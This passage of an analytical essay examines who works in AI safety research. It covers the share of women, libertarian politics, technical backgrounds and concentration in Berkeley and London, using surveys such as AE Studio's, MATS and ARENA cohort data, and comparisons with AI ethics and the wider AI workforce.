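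The same problem affects *Why do EA events attract more men than women?*, an account of two discussions held in London in 2018 with four men and three women. The women were all regulars. They had sometimes experienced harassment and disliked the anti-feminist opinions they heard at events, but said these were not a major factor in whether they came.

Rethink Priorities said it would examine attrition in a later post, though its outline for the 2024 series does not list one. It already has the data for a better test. It could check whether women's share of the people who joined in a given year, such as 2017, falls from one survey to the next. It could also match individuals between 2022 and 2024, as it did for politics, and compare how many women and men were missing from the later survey.

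## AI safety researchers and trainees, 2022 to 2026

Women make up about three in ten of the people now training for AI safety research, compared with about one in ten of the alignment researchers who answered a survey in 2024. The field has grown fast enough for its makeup to change quickly. By a rough count, it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so at least 700 of the 1,100 were new. But most of the evidence of change comes from applicants and trainees, and much less covers the senior researchers who supervise them.

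### How large the field is

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people working in technical AI safety research grew from about 300 to 600. The number in policy, governance and advocacy grew from about 100 to 500, nearly half the field. This probably makes the field less technical than the communities it grew out of, since policy and advocacy jobs generally don't require a computer science degree.

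The fivefold growth in non-technical work may be exaggerated. In the 2025 count, 294 of the 489 non-technical workers belonged to organisations founded in 2022 or earlier, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now. Some of these organisations may have expanded quickly, but the 2022 count may also have left out many of their staff. The 2025 count also lists the research group Apart Research twice and includes 25 people at a Cambridge centre where one researcher guessed that only a quarter of the work was relevant. It misses academics who work on safety in departments that don't use the label.

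A contractor who spent several weeks of 2026 mapping the field for MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London, ran into similar problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a funder who held senior positions at four organisations, and a scheme for young researchers that spends perhaps 10–25% of its effort on AI. Olson’s *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) suggests that everyone focused on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. The totals are good enough to show the scale of the growth, but they don’t cover the workers’ sex or politics.

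### The AE Studio survey

AE Studio ran the most detailed survey of working researchers. In spring 2024 the company posted a form on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. About 125 people took part, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that 18% of respondents were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

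The donations came to about $3,720, enough for 93 people, so about a quarter of the respondents may have failed to meet the conditions or not claimed the donation. The company kept the whole sample because stricter rules made no statistically significant difference to the main results.

Men made up 84% of respondents and outnumbered women nine to one. These figures imply that women were about 9% of respondents, or roughly 12 people, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The remaining 7% or so were neither men nor women or left the question blank. Most respondents were under 30. The sample was heavily male even though most respondents were fairly new, with only about 40% involved in alignment for two years or more.

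About nine in ten LessWrong readers are male by sex at birth, so a survey advertised there would have found few women even if the field had more. Researchers in universities and governments who never read the site had little chance to answer. The survey also covered only technical alignment research, so its ratio of men to women may not hold for the whole field of 1,100 people.

About 55% of respondents called themselves progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. The company grouped many unusual written answers under "other" and did not report libertarians separately. It also included a scale measuring how strongly people value individual freedom, resist government control and defend a right to personal wealth. Scores formed a rough bell curve with a slight lean towards liberty. A group dominated by libertarians would presumably have clustered near the top of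 the scale.

More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, a majority that would have been surprising on the Extropian list. The liberty score was the most useful single predictor of a person's answer. Berg and colleagues do not report the direction of this relationship, but people who valued liberty more were presumably less supportive of a pause. So libertarian values may still divide alignment researchers on policy, even though most of these researchers lean left.

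Respondents also took personality tests and scored higher than a general sample on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), openness to ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion. The comparison figures came from the paper that validated the test, so differences in age or education could explain part of the gap. Respondents overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued hard work and the ability to collaborate.

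### Controlling AI or coexisting with it

Berg and colleagues report that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI instead of coexisting with it. Women were also slightly less likely to think alignment researchers need a background in computing, mathematics, physics or engineering, and more likely to want the field to draw on other disciplines. The company concluded that women had "meaningfully different views" on basic questions and that the field should try to recruit more of them.

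The sample included only about 12 women, so this is weak evidence at most. If the standard deviation on the five-point scale was about one point, the women's average would have to differ from that of the 105 men by about 0.6 points to be distinguishable from chance. The company also compared men and women on many questions and chose which differences to present, and some differences would be expected by chance. Overall, more than 55% of respondents agreed with drawing on other disciplines.

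Among 719 people who applied for MATS's summer 2024 or winter 2024–25 programme and gave their gender, men and women differed in the research they wanted to do. Men's interest most exceeded women's in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the components of a neural network compute. Women were more interested than men in AI governance, where their lead was largest, and in cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people with different goals can work together.

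Cooperative AI has only a loose connection to the preference for coexistence among women in AE Studio's survey. Much cooperative AI research consists of game theory and experiments with several AI agents, and someone could enjoy that work while thinking that people should keep AI under strict control. Previous training is a simpler explanation for the overall pattern. MATS estimates that men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics and 60% in mathematics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities.

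These comparisons show how popular each subject was within each sex, so they do not mean that most applicants interested in governance were women. For example, if 40% of women and 30% of men chose governance, and three men applied for every woman, men would still outnumber women in governance by more than two to one.

Even so, surveys of technical researchers probably understate women's share of the field, because women tend to prefer governance work. About 500 of the field's 1,100 workers in 2025 were non-technical. If women's share were ten percentage points higher among them than among technical workers, women's share of the whole field would be about 4.5 points higher than their share of technical workers.

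### Applicants, fellows and mentors at MATS

MATS pairs trainees, called scholars, with established researchers for several months. In winter 2023–24, it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. Women made up about 20% of the scholars and 8% of the mentors, which is only one or two mentors. About 18% of applicants for that round were women, so the scholars were about as male as the applicants.

Half a year later, the ratio among applicants for summer 2024 was 2.6 men per woman, or 28% women. This apparently sudden change may be based on only about 200 of the 1,184 people who applied for that round. Over two rounds, 719 applicants gave their gender, and about 517 of them seem to have applied for winter 2024–25.

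The rise was slower in later rounds. The shares in the table are calculated from the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, with non-binary people included in the totals. "Passed" means mentors judged the applicant good enough, though the analysis uses a substitute measure for the two earlier rounds.

| Round | Women among applicants | Women among those who passed | Men who passed | Women who passed |
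|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 30% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 21% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 31% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 28% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women's share of applicants rose by about seven percentage points between the first and last of these rounds, more than chance would explain. The main weakness is that about 41% of the applicants over the four rounds have no recorded gender. If men became less willing to report their gender, women's share would appear to rise even with the same applicants.

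Women's share of those who passed rose and fell without a clear trend, but the numbers were small, and only 12 women passed in summer 2025. Over all four rounds, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. For the summer 2026 round, MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with a central, partly blind review, with no obvious effect on women's chances. Men outnumber women among MATS fellows mainly because more men apply.

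ARENA, a smaller programme, has reached a similar balance. It is a five-week bootcamp in London that teaches programming skills for AI safety research. Seven of its 26 participants in mid-2026 were women, as were ten of the 29 in the round before, or 31% across both rounds. The difference between the rounds could easily be due to chance.

The share of women among these trainees is much closer to the 26% in effective altruism than to the 9% in AE Studio's survey. A MATS organiser asked whether AE Studio's newer respondents were also less male. The company found about five men per woman among people with under six months' experience and eight per woman among those with under a year. So few women took the survey that one or two could have produced this pattern, but it fits a change that had only just begun in early 2024.

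### Why the workforce changes more slowly than its intake

New trainees join an existing workforce, so the makeup of the workforce changes more slowly than that of its intake. Suppose 10% of the 400 workers in 2022 were women, 28% of the 700 people who joined by 2025 were women, and nobody left. The field would then have 236 women (40 + 196) among 1,100 workers, or about 21%.

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 10% comes from technical researchers who saw a post on LessWrong, and many of them had joined after 2022. The 28% comes from applicants to one programme in one summer, and the share among people hired may differ. If women were 20% of the people who joined, as they were among MATS scholars in winter 2023–24, the result would be 16%. The result would also change if women left sooner than men, or if the growing policy organisations hired many more women than the technical ones.

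More generally, when N workers gain J new colleagues and nobody leaves, the gap between women's share of the workforce and their share of the intake shrinks to N/(N + J) of its original size. In the example, the gap shrinks from 18 percentage points to 18 × 400/1,100, or about 6.5. If the field then doubled to 2,200 with the same share of women among newcomers, the gap would halve, and women would still make up only about 25% of the workforce.

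Senior positions should change even more slowly, because organisations fill them with people who entered the field years earlier. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise beginners. As a result, organisations hire very selectively and turn away promising newcomers. This favours experienced people, most of whom entered when the field was smaller and probably more male.

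Training has expanded much faster than supervision. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field in 2025. Some will do more than one fellowship, and many will not find a job in the field. Trainees could therefore become much more demographically varied several years before the staff of AI safety organisations do.

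MATS now has about 100 mentors per round, five times as many as in winter 2023–24. A new count of women mentors would show whether the gender balance has also begun to change among the people who choose and supervise trainees.

### How technical the newcomers are

The trainees' previous jobs have become more varied. In autumn 2025, six of ARENA's 27 participants were software engineers, and the others included students, data scientists and a few people from fields such as medical technology. By mid-2026, only one of its 26 participants was working as a software engineer, and twelve had or were pursuing doctorates, in subjects that included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Both groups were small, so the shift could reverse in the next round. ARENA also still selects people for their skill in Python programming and advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety.

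MATS also rewards technical skill. For its summer 2026 empirical research track, it scored applicants 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution (machine-learning engineering, software engineering and mathematics) and 15% on soft skills. Although people in the field say they want outsiders, MATS also used a multiplier to reduce the research scores of applicants whose experience was far from the projects they had applied for. Someone from a distant field who earned eight points for research would keep only 4.8.

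A coding test may have excluded people for little benefit. MATS (2026) analyzed three rounds of results from CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. When an applicant who passed was compared with one who did not, the one who passed had the higher CodeSignal score 70–78% of the time. Among the people admitted, however, the score had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings of their work. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had done well on the test, which left little variation to measure. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. That could help scientists who program less fluently, but it would not necessarily admit more women, since women already passed about as often as men.

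Contacts within the field also matter. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted an applicant's success better than any other kind of reference. Such people may know best what the work requires, but newcomers are less likely to know them. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* summarises an optional survey of 123 former fellows. Most respondents worked at AI safety organisations, and they credited the programme with giving them connections and a stronger CV more often than with teaching them skills. Happy and successful alumni were probably more likely to reply, but their answers suggest that one purpose of a fellowship is to bring people into a network that earlier members joined through mailing lists and websites.

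The trend in applicants' education is less clear. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that applicants are slowly becoming less formally qualified, but in its own figures, the share with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over the four rounds to early 2026, then dropped to 8% in summer 2026. The education categories for the summer round add up to only 75%, compared with at least 98% in earlier rounds, so much of the drop is probably due to missing answers.

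The field began recruiting from outside science more recently. Impact Academy helps experienced professionals move into AI safety from unrelated careers. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS had mostly seen programmers, new graduates and rationalists make that move, and welcomed an effort to find lawyers and actuaries. This is one person's impression, but it fits the growth in policy work, which needs such professionals' skills.

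### Berkeley, London and elsewhere

Berkeley and London are the main places where people train for AI safety research. Fellows can do the main part of the MATS programme in either city, though most have chosen Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. ARENA runs its bootcamps at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several organisations share. In 2026, ARENA participants rated working there 9.4 out of 10, and many said they had learned most about the wider field over shared meals.

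The headcount of 1,100 has no breakdown by city, so it can't show what fraction works in the Bay Area. A large Californian share would not be unusual for AI. CSET's *AI Hubs in the United States* placed 27% of American AI employment in San Francisco, twice as much as in New York. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* found nearly a quarter of generative AI job postings in the Bay Area in the year to July 2023. Both figures predate most of the field's recent growth, and AI companies may have become more or less concentrated since.

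London's importance comes more from particular institutions, including Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. The British and Californian communities also differ in outlook, according to *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, which argues that putting too many people in one place encourages groupthink. The essay argues for opening new hubs, so it may overstate the benefits of distance.

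Since 2022, governments have created jobs outside California. In the 2025 count, the UK institute had about 75 workers, the European AI Office 50 and the American government's centre for AI standards 10. Together they make up about 12% of the field. But when the UK institute had just over 30 staff in London, it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit technical staff and work with the companies there, according to a trade press report reproduced by Longterm Wiki.

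Organisations elsewhere are easy to miss. An unofficial directory, Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, lists 117 organisations in 16 countries, though at least one entry is marked as having an unconfirmed safety mission. The headcount includes five groups based in China with about 45 workers between them, or 4% of the field, which seems very low for a country with so many AI researchers. Its compiler found organisations through Google searches and an AI research tool, and a reader advised checking Chinese research institutes for missing ones.

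The 2025 count gives the China AI Safety and Development Association ten workers, but the contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe it as a network with no staff and almost no budget, through which existing Chinese institutions advise their government and represent the country abroad. The contractor thought Chinese researchers might be coordinating better than Western ones. A count based on payrolls could leave out most of what such a network does.

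Language affects the surveys in a similar way. AE Studio used a Google form, which mainland China blocks, so the survey could not have reached many Chinese researchers, however many there were.

People come to the English-language programmes from many countries. ARENA's autumn 2025 participants included people from Kenya, Argentina, the Philippines and South Korea, and the mid-2026 round drew people from India and Argentina. But they had to travel to London and study in English, so these courses can make the field more international while it remains English-speaking. The headcount includes no organisation obviously based in India, Africa or Latin America. This is weak evidence that none exist, because its compiler missed groups in better-known places.

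### Programmes for women

Several organisations have tried to bring more women into the field. In summer 2023, Epoch and FRI, two groups that study forecasting and trends in AI, ran a mentorship programme for women, non-binary and transgender people that required no previous experience. Apart Research later held a Women in AI Safety hackathon, which drew more than 350 participants worldwide, according to 42AI's *Hackathon Women in AI Safety*. Successif, which advises people on changing careers, has drawn on its work with women for BlueDot Impact's London *Workshop* on getting more women into AI safety.

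Athena has the most detailed record. Its founder, Claire Short, had been a MATS fellow and described AI alignment as a male-dominated field whose culture could be very unwelcoming. The programme accepts women and people of other marginalised genders with some research or technical experience. In its first round, 12 mentors worked with 13 fellows, who spent a week together in Oxford and then worked remotely for two months. Some fellows went on to MATS and similar programmes.

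When Athena sought money for a second round, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda asked what evidence there was that it had made a difference, since participants who went on to MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied that feedback had been positive but that she had not asked participants what they would have done without the programme. The closest question she had asked was whether it would offer advantages for entering the field that they could not find elsewhere. Ten said yes, one thought other AI fellowships were also good, and one answered "to some extent". These answers show that participants valued the programme but do not establish whether it changed their careers.

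Of the people who took BlueDot Impact's 2022 AI alignment course, which was open to both sexes, 123 were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when it began. The organisers estimated that only 20 of them would not otherwise have been doing so, and that the course had helped another 85 get there sooner or do better. These estimates depend partly on what graduates said about their own plans, but they are much more cautious than crediting the course with all 123.

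Athena ran again. *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* (2025) advertised ten weeks of remote mentoring and a retreat. Even if all 13 fellows in a round applied to MATS afterwards, they could account for very little of the change there, since 430 women applied for summer 2026. MATS does not try to separate the effect of recruitment efforts from changes in who was interested in AI safety.

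A reader of *Announcing Athena* objected to the research its organisers had used to justify the women-only programme. One source was a study of seven women on a software engineering course, which had no control group and in which the researcher took part. Another followed 74 participants in a women-in-science programme and relied mainly on their favourable opinions of it. A magazine article described male scientists who had overlooked women's needs in medicine and car safety, but the reader doubted that this applied to technical AI work, since AI systems are neither male nor female. The reader would have accepted the simpler justification that some women prefer women-only programmes and that offering one helps recruitment.

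These objections to the studies are sound, and they weaken the claim that mixed teams do better technical research, but they don't disprove it. The objection about medicine and cars is less persuasive for governance, which deals with how AI affects people, than for research on how neural networks work internally.

Another reader defended Athena without relying on the studies, arguing that if AI safety needs every capable person and some stay away because they feel unwelcome, the field loses talent whether or not diversity improves research. This argument depends on which people are scarce. ARENA received 571 applications for about 30 places in 2026, and MATS received 2,210 for about 120, so the field has plenty of people who want to enter but lacks senior researchers. On this argument, a programme would do most good by recruiting women who could soon supervise others, or by persuading experienced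 women to stay.

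## Inherited from the founders or shared with computing

Women make up 22% of AI professionals worldwide, according to Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024). A field that hires from that workforce would be mostly male even without the Extropians' influence. Of the five traits, libertarian politics is the most likely to have come from the founders, and technical training is the least likely. The shortage of women comes mostly from computing, but the communities closest to the founders have been more male than the makeup of computing would explain.

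### Four tests

A trait is inherited if a group has it because its founders had it and recruited people like themselves. It is shared if any group that recruits programmers and mathematicians would have it too. Four questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Is the trait more common in the group than in its recruiting pool?
2. Is there a known route by which the founders could have passed it on?
3. Is it weaker in parts of the field with looser ties to the founders?
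4. Does it fade among people who joined more recently?

A "yes" to any of these questions is evidence for inheritance, but not proof. If a group is more male than its recruiting pool, something besides computing must explain the difference, but that could be the subject rather than the founders, since worries about superhuman machines might appeal more to men whoever raises them. If a trait declines while its base rate stays the same, computing cannot have been sustaining all of it. But if the trait persists, either explanation could be right, because later members may go on recruiting people like themselves.

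### How new people reach the field

The founders could have shaped later members only if they had some way of reaching them. Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) describe several in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, finds forums that debate the future of AI, takes a job building language models, and spends free time reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

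In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, with some philosophy. They read the same few books. 80,000 Hours told them that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and listed places to apply on its job board.

Money brought in people with no earlier ties to the community. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the fund, which closed after his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed had thought the community might dissolve too, but it kept growing.

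Ahmed, a critic of the field, thinks much of its work is too speculative. The study is about how ideas and careers spread, and it doesn't measure how many people in the field are men, women or libertarians. People can learn Bostrom's arguments from a reading list without picking up anyone's politics.

A funder's survey gives a better idea of how much the founders influenced people directly. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, asked 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Many were in AI. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports what they listed, unprompted, among their top four influences.

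| Influence | Share who listed it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% |

The last four rows add up to 70 mentions, so at least 79% of respondents listed none of the four. Asya's team funded many of the programmes near the top and ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so it had an interest in the result. People may also remember an essay they read at 16 less well than the programme that got them a job.

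The founders' writing also reached people indirectly. In one of the career stories Asya collected, someone handed the future founder of Apollo, an AI safety organisation, a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. One of MATS's leaders had read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at school, but did not expect advanced AI soon until he encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. Asya chose these stories because the people in them went on to do important work, so the stories don't show how common such routes are.

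Most recent entrants have therefore come through organisations that younger people set up, often on university campuses. A trait that depended on direct contact with the founders should have weakened as these organisations grew, but it could last longer if insiders kept choosing the newcomers. Insiders have had plenty of opportunity to do so, because researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes.

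### How male is computing?

Interface, a European think tank, searched 659 million career profiles for people with an AI job title or at least one of 11 AI skills, and estimated their sex from their first names. It found nearly 1.6 million people, about 63% of whom qualified on skills alone. Someone who lists machine learning on a profile may rarely use it, so this pool is much wider than AI research.

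*Talent in, Talent out*, Interface's 2026 update, counts AI researchers and engineers separately. On average across the EU countries in its sample, women were 36.7% of people with an interest in AI but no technical AI role, 24.9% of software and data professionals, and 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers. A language model sorted the profiles, with 80% accuracy on a test set. It probably misclassified some software and data professionals as AI researchers or engineers, so the true share of women in that group may be slightly lower.

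Hiring figures come from LinkedIn data reported in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). Figures on people who publish research come from *Diversity in Software Engineering Conferences and Journals* (2023) and *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of 327 people who study how computers process language.

| Group | Women | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI professionals worldwide, 2024 | 22% | First names |
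| Entry-level AI professionals, 2024 | 29% | First names |
| Senior AI executives, 2024 | Under 15% | First names |
| AI researchers and engineers, EU, 2025 | 20.9% | First names |
| New hires in US AI jobs, 2025 | 26% | LinkedIn profiles |
| Language-processing researchers, 2022 | 25% | Survey |
| Software engineering authors | 24–26% | Published papers |

Estimates of women's share of the AI workforce depend a good deal on how that workforce is defined. Interface also cites an International Labour Organization estimate of about 30% for 2022, eight points above its own figure for 2024. A difference of two or three points between AI safety and one of these base rates therefore means very little.

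### LessWrong, researchers and trainees against the base rates

Classifying people by first name produces only two groups, and a transgender woman who uses a woman's name is counted as a woman. The closest equivalent in the 2023 LessWrong census is the share of women among everyone who identified as a man or a woman. That share was 16.9% (84 of 498), with a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which is five points below Interface's 22%.

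The true excess of men is probably larger, because only 57% of LessWrong respondents were in computing. If women were 22% of those people and 35% of the rest, who included physicists, mathematicians and other engineers, they would have been about 28% of respondents, well above the actual 17%. The Terasem survey of transhumanists supports this, since at least 84% of its respondents outside technical work were men.

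About 10% of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey were women, or perhaps 15% at the top of the margin of error, compared with 20.9% of AI researchers and engineers in the EU. But the survey recruited through LessWrong, so some of the gap may come from the site's readership.

The newest trainees include a larger share of women than the older communities. Women were 31% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 and 31% of participants across two ARENA rounds, close to Interface's 29% for entry-level AI work and slightly above LinkedIn's 26% for new hires. This suggests that whatever made the older communities more male than computing has lost most of its effect on who applies. It doesn't show that AI safety now has a larger share of women than the AI industry, because MATS's gender data has gaps and governance work appeals to women.

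Women's share of MATS applicants rose by about seven percentage points in four rounds, while the International Labour Organization's estimate of their share of the AI workforce rose by four points in six years. In Germany, women's share of AI researchers and engineers fell from 21.4% to 19.3% in one year. The share at MATS rose too fast for changes in the workforce to explain it.

The people who run AI safety are best compared with senior people in AI. One or two of MATS's 20 mentors in winter 2023–24 were women. If 15% of senior people in AI are women, a group of 20 would typically include three, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

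### AI ethics as a comparison

AI ethics deals with harms such as hiring software that discriminates and face recognition that leads to wrongful arrests. Its researchers draw on the same technical disciplines as AI safety researchers but seldom collaborate with them. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces the field's main conference, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), to a 2014 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If the demographics of computing alone determined who joined, AI ethics and AI safety should have a similar demographic makeup.

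*Are AI ethics conferences different and more diverse* (Acuna and Liang, 2021) compared 381 publications from two AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, with 14,179 from ten large AI conferences, all from 2018 to 2020. It estimated authors' sex from their names. Men were 67.6% of authors at the ethics conferences and 78.8% at the others. The difference of 11.2 points is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both shares fell over the period, by 12 and 9 points, and are probably lower now.

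Authors' disciplines explain much of the difference. Acuna and Liang found that 70% of AI ethics authors worked mainly in computer science or AI, compared with 88% at the big conferences. Medicine, economics, psychology and sociology were among the ten most common fields in AI ethics. If women had been 21% of the technical authors, as at the big conferences, and 45% of the rest, they would have been 28% of the total. The actual figure was 32%, give or take about five points. AI ethics therefore had roughly as many women as expected from its recruiting pool, while LessWrong had far fewer.

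This is evidence that the founders made a difference, but AI ethics also had a different subject, discrimination, which women may have more reason to study. If the subject were the main cause, women who knew a lot about AI risk should still have cared much less about it than men did. But among effective altruists in 2024, men were only slightly keener than women on protecting the long-term future. People who join effective altruism are unusual, so this weakens the subject explanation without ruling it out.

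AI ethics had different founders from AI safety, but it was not representative either. White authors made up 52% of authors in AI ethics, compared with 37% at the large AI conferences, and Black authors made up about 3% in both. Tafesse writes in *Blooming in Muddy Waters* that scholars of colour have set much of the field's agenda but remain underrepresented at its conferences.

The most direct evidence on how the founders affected the sex ratio comes from effective altruism, where women were about 15% of the people who found the movement through LessWrong and 34% of those who found it through 80,000 Hours. Since both groups joined the same movement, the difference probably comes from who saw each website. Libertarianism does not seem to have caused the male majority, because the World Transhumanist Association moved well to the left of the Extropians and was still 90% male.

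Computing is very probably the main reason that AI safety has more men than women. It is fairly likely that the founders' websites and social circles added to the imbalance. It is less certain that their effect has disappeared among newcomers, because the evidence comes from two training programmes.

### Libertarians

A base rate for libertarians is harder to find, because pollsters usually ask Americans about their party or their place on a scale from liberal to conservative. Surveys of effective altruists give a rough upper limit for people with technical training. About half of respondents in 2018 and 2019 had studied computer science, and 7.3% of respondents in 2024 were libertarian. Even if all the libertarians had studied computer science, they would make up only about 15% of that half. On LessWrong, 27% of all respondents were libertarian.

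Effective altruism may put some libertarians off, and its survey uses its own question about politics, so 15% is not a strict upper limit for programmers in general. But a survey in AI ethics supports the same conclusion. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 people who had written, reviewed or organised for the conference, and 60 replied. About three quarters of the respondents had expertise in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The most common write-in answer was "socialist".

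If 7.3% of the whole group had been libertarian, as in effective altruism, a random sample of 54 would have less than a 2% chance of including no libertarians. At LessWrong's 27%, the chance would be practically zero. But the sample was not random, because the response rate was low, and libertarians might have been reluctant to answer. Laufer and colleagues all described themselves as on the left, and they did the study partly because they were concerned about the lack of political variety at FAccT. Still, a technical education alone clearly does not make people libertarians.

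Libertarianism had a clear route from the founders to LessWrong. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had both been on the Extropian list, which had many libertarians, and their blog posts attracted the site's first readers. The site's subject, clear thinking, has no obvious connection with small government, so its libertarians are harder to attribute to the subject than the shortage of women was. American politics cannot explain them, since in 2024 the American respondents were less libertarian than the rest.

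Libertarians are much rarer in effective altruism than on LessWrong, which is closer to the founders. Their share on LessWrong hardly changed over ten years, even though most of the readers were replaced. Few of the later readers would have known the founders, so personal acquaintance cannot explain why the share held steady. The old essays are still online, however, and may keep attracting people with similar politics.

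LessWrong thus probably inherited its libertarianism, and the evidence for this is stronger than for any other trait. How much of that libertarianism reached today's AI safety researchers is much less clear, because AE Studio's survey did not report libertarians separately. The survey's left-leaning majority resembles the one in AI ethics and can be explained without reference to the 1990s.

### Technical training

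The technical background of AI safety researchers is almost certainly shared with computing rather than inherited from the founders. Technical safety research requires programming and mathematics, so programmers and mathematicians would dominate it whoever had founded the field. The same pattern appears in AI ethics, where most early authors were computer scientists even though the founders came from outside transhumanism and the subject overlaps with law and sociology.

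The founders may have had more influence on which other disciplines joined them. Ahmed says philosophy is the main non-technical subject among recruits to AI safety, which fits a field whose early leaders included Bostrom and the Oxford philosophers of effective altruism. In AI ethics, 39% of respondents to Laufer and colleagues' survey claimed expertise in the humanities, social sciences or arts, and some of them also had technical expertise. Ahmed thinks AI safety is less interdisciplinary than people claim and borrows selectively from philosophy and geopolitics.

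No survey has counted disciplines in the same way in both fields, so the founders' influence on the mix of disciplines is only a reasonable guess. That influence should also be weakening as policy and advocacy jobs bring in people who never studied philosophy or programming.

### Country and language

AI ethics was even more concentrated in English-speaking countries than the communities behind AI safety. American institutions accounted for 74% of authorships at AI ethics conferences and British ones for 9%, while Americans are about half of LessWrong respondents and a third of effective altruists. At the ten large AI conferences, American institutions had 42% of authorships, Chinese ones 19% and British ones 4%. Chinese institutions had only eight authorships in AI ethics over three years.

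AI safety and AI ethics thus both ended up with many Americans and few Chinese researchers, despite having different founders. The Extropian list cannot have caused this in AI ethics. The causes may differ between the two fields, but AI safety's use of English is more likely a feature of international research on the effects of AI than an inheritance from its founders. The evidence is indirect, because AI safety has no comparable count of authors by country.

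AI safety seems to have neglected India when compared with the whole AI workforce, but looks fairly ordinary when compared with published researchers, so the choice of base rate matters. The 2025 headcount of AI safety organisations includes none obviously based in India. By Interface's count, India has more than 16% of the global AI workforce, and Bengaluru alone has over 207,000 AI professionals, more than twice as many as any American city. But India's lead is in software and other supporting roles. The United States has the most AI researchers and engineers, and India was not among the top ten countries at the large AI conferences.

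### The Bay Area

According to Interface, San Francisco has 3.34 AI researchers and engineers for every 1,000 inhabitants, the highest concentration in the United States. Organizations that wanted to hire them had good reason to open an office nearby, regardless of what the Extropians had done there in the 1990s. Even the Singularity Institute had moved to the area from Atlanta.

The density of AI workers doesn't fully explain where AI safety is concentrated. Seattle has 2.81 AI researchers and engineers per 1,000 inhabitants and Amsterdam has 2.46, but the main AI safety training programmes are in Berkeley and London. Ahmed describes the movement as "Bay Area meets Oxbridge", and the earlier communities had institutions in both places. The rationalists gathered around Berkeley, and Bostrom and the first effective altruists were at Oxford.

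Once a centre exists, it draws in people who had not planned to live there. A student in one of Asya's stories went to a retreat in the Bay Area in 2022, expecting to stay three days. Someone he met there offered him a teaching post at a programming bootcamp run by the AI safety group Redwood Research. He stayed six weeks, and the post led to an internship. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, now houses several AI safety organisations and runs fellowships, so such meetings are likely to continue.

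The field probably shares its presence in the Bay Area with the AI industry, but the prominence of Berkeley and Oxford within the field probably comes from the earlier communities. Without a headcount by city, it is impossible to say how many jobs this affects.

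## Did a narrow membership create blind spots?

Critics blame the field's narrow membership for five omissions: present-day discrimination, the treatment of workers, the concentration of power, non-Western thought, and who gets to decide which risks humanity takes. Membership probably best explains the neglect of workers and non-Western thought. Funding or method better explains the other three omissions. These judgements are tentative because there is no way to test how the field would have developed with different founders.

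The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The founders and most later members shared a background.
2. People's backgrounds affect which problems they notice and how much weight they give them.
3. Nobody outside the group corrected the result.
4. The field therefore neglected particular problems.

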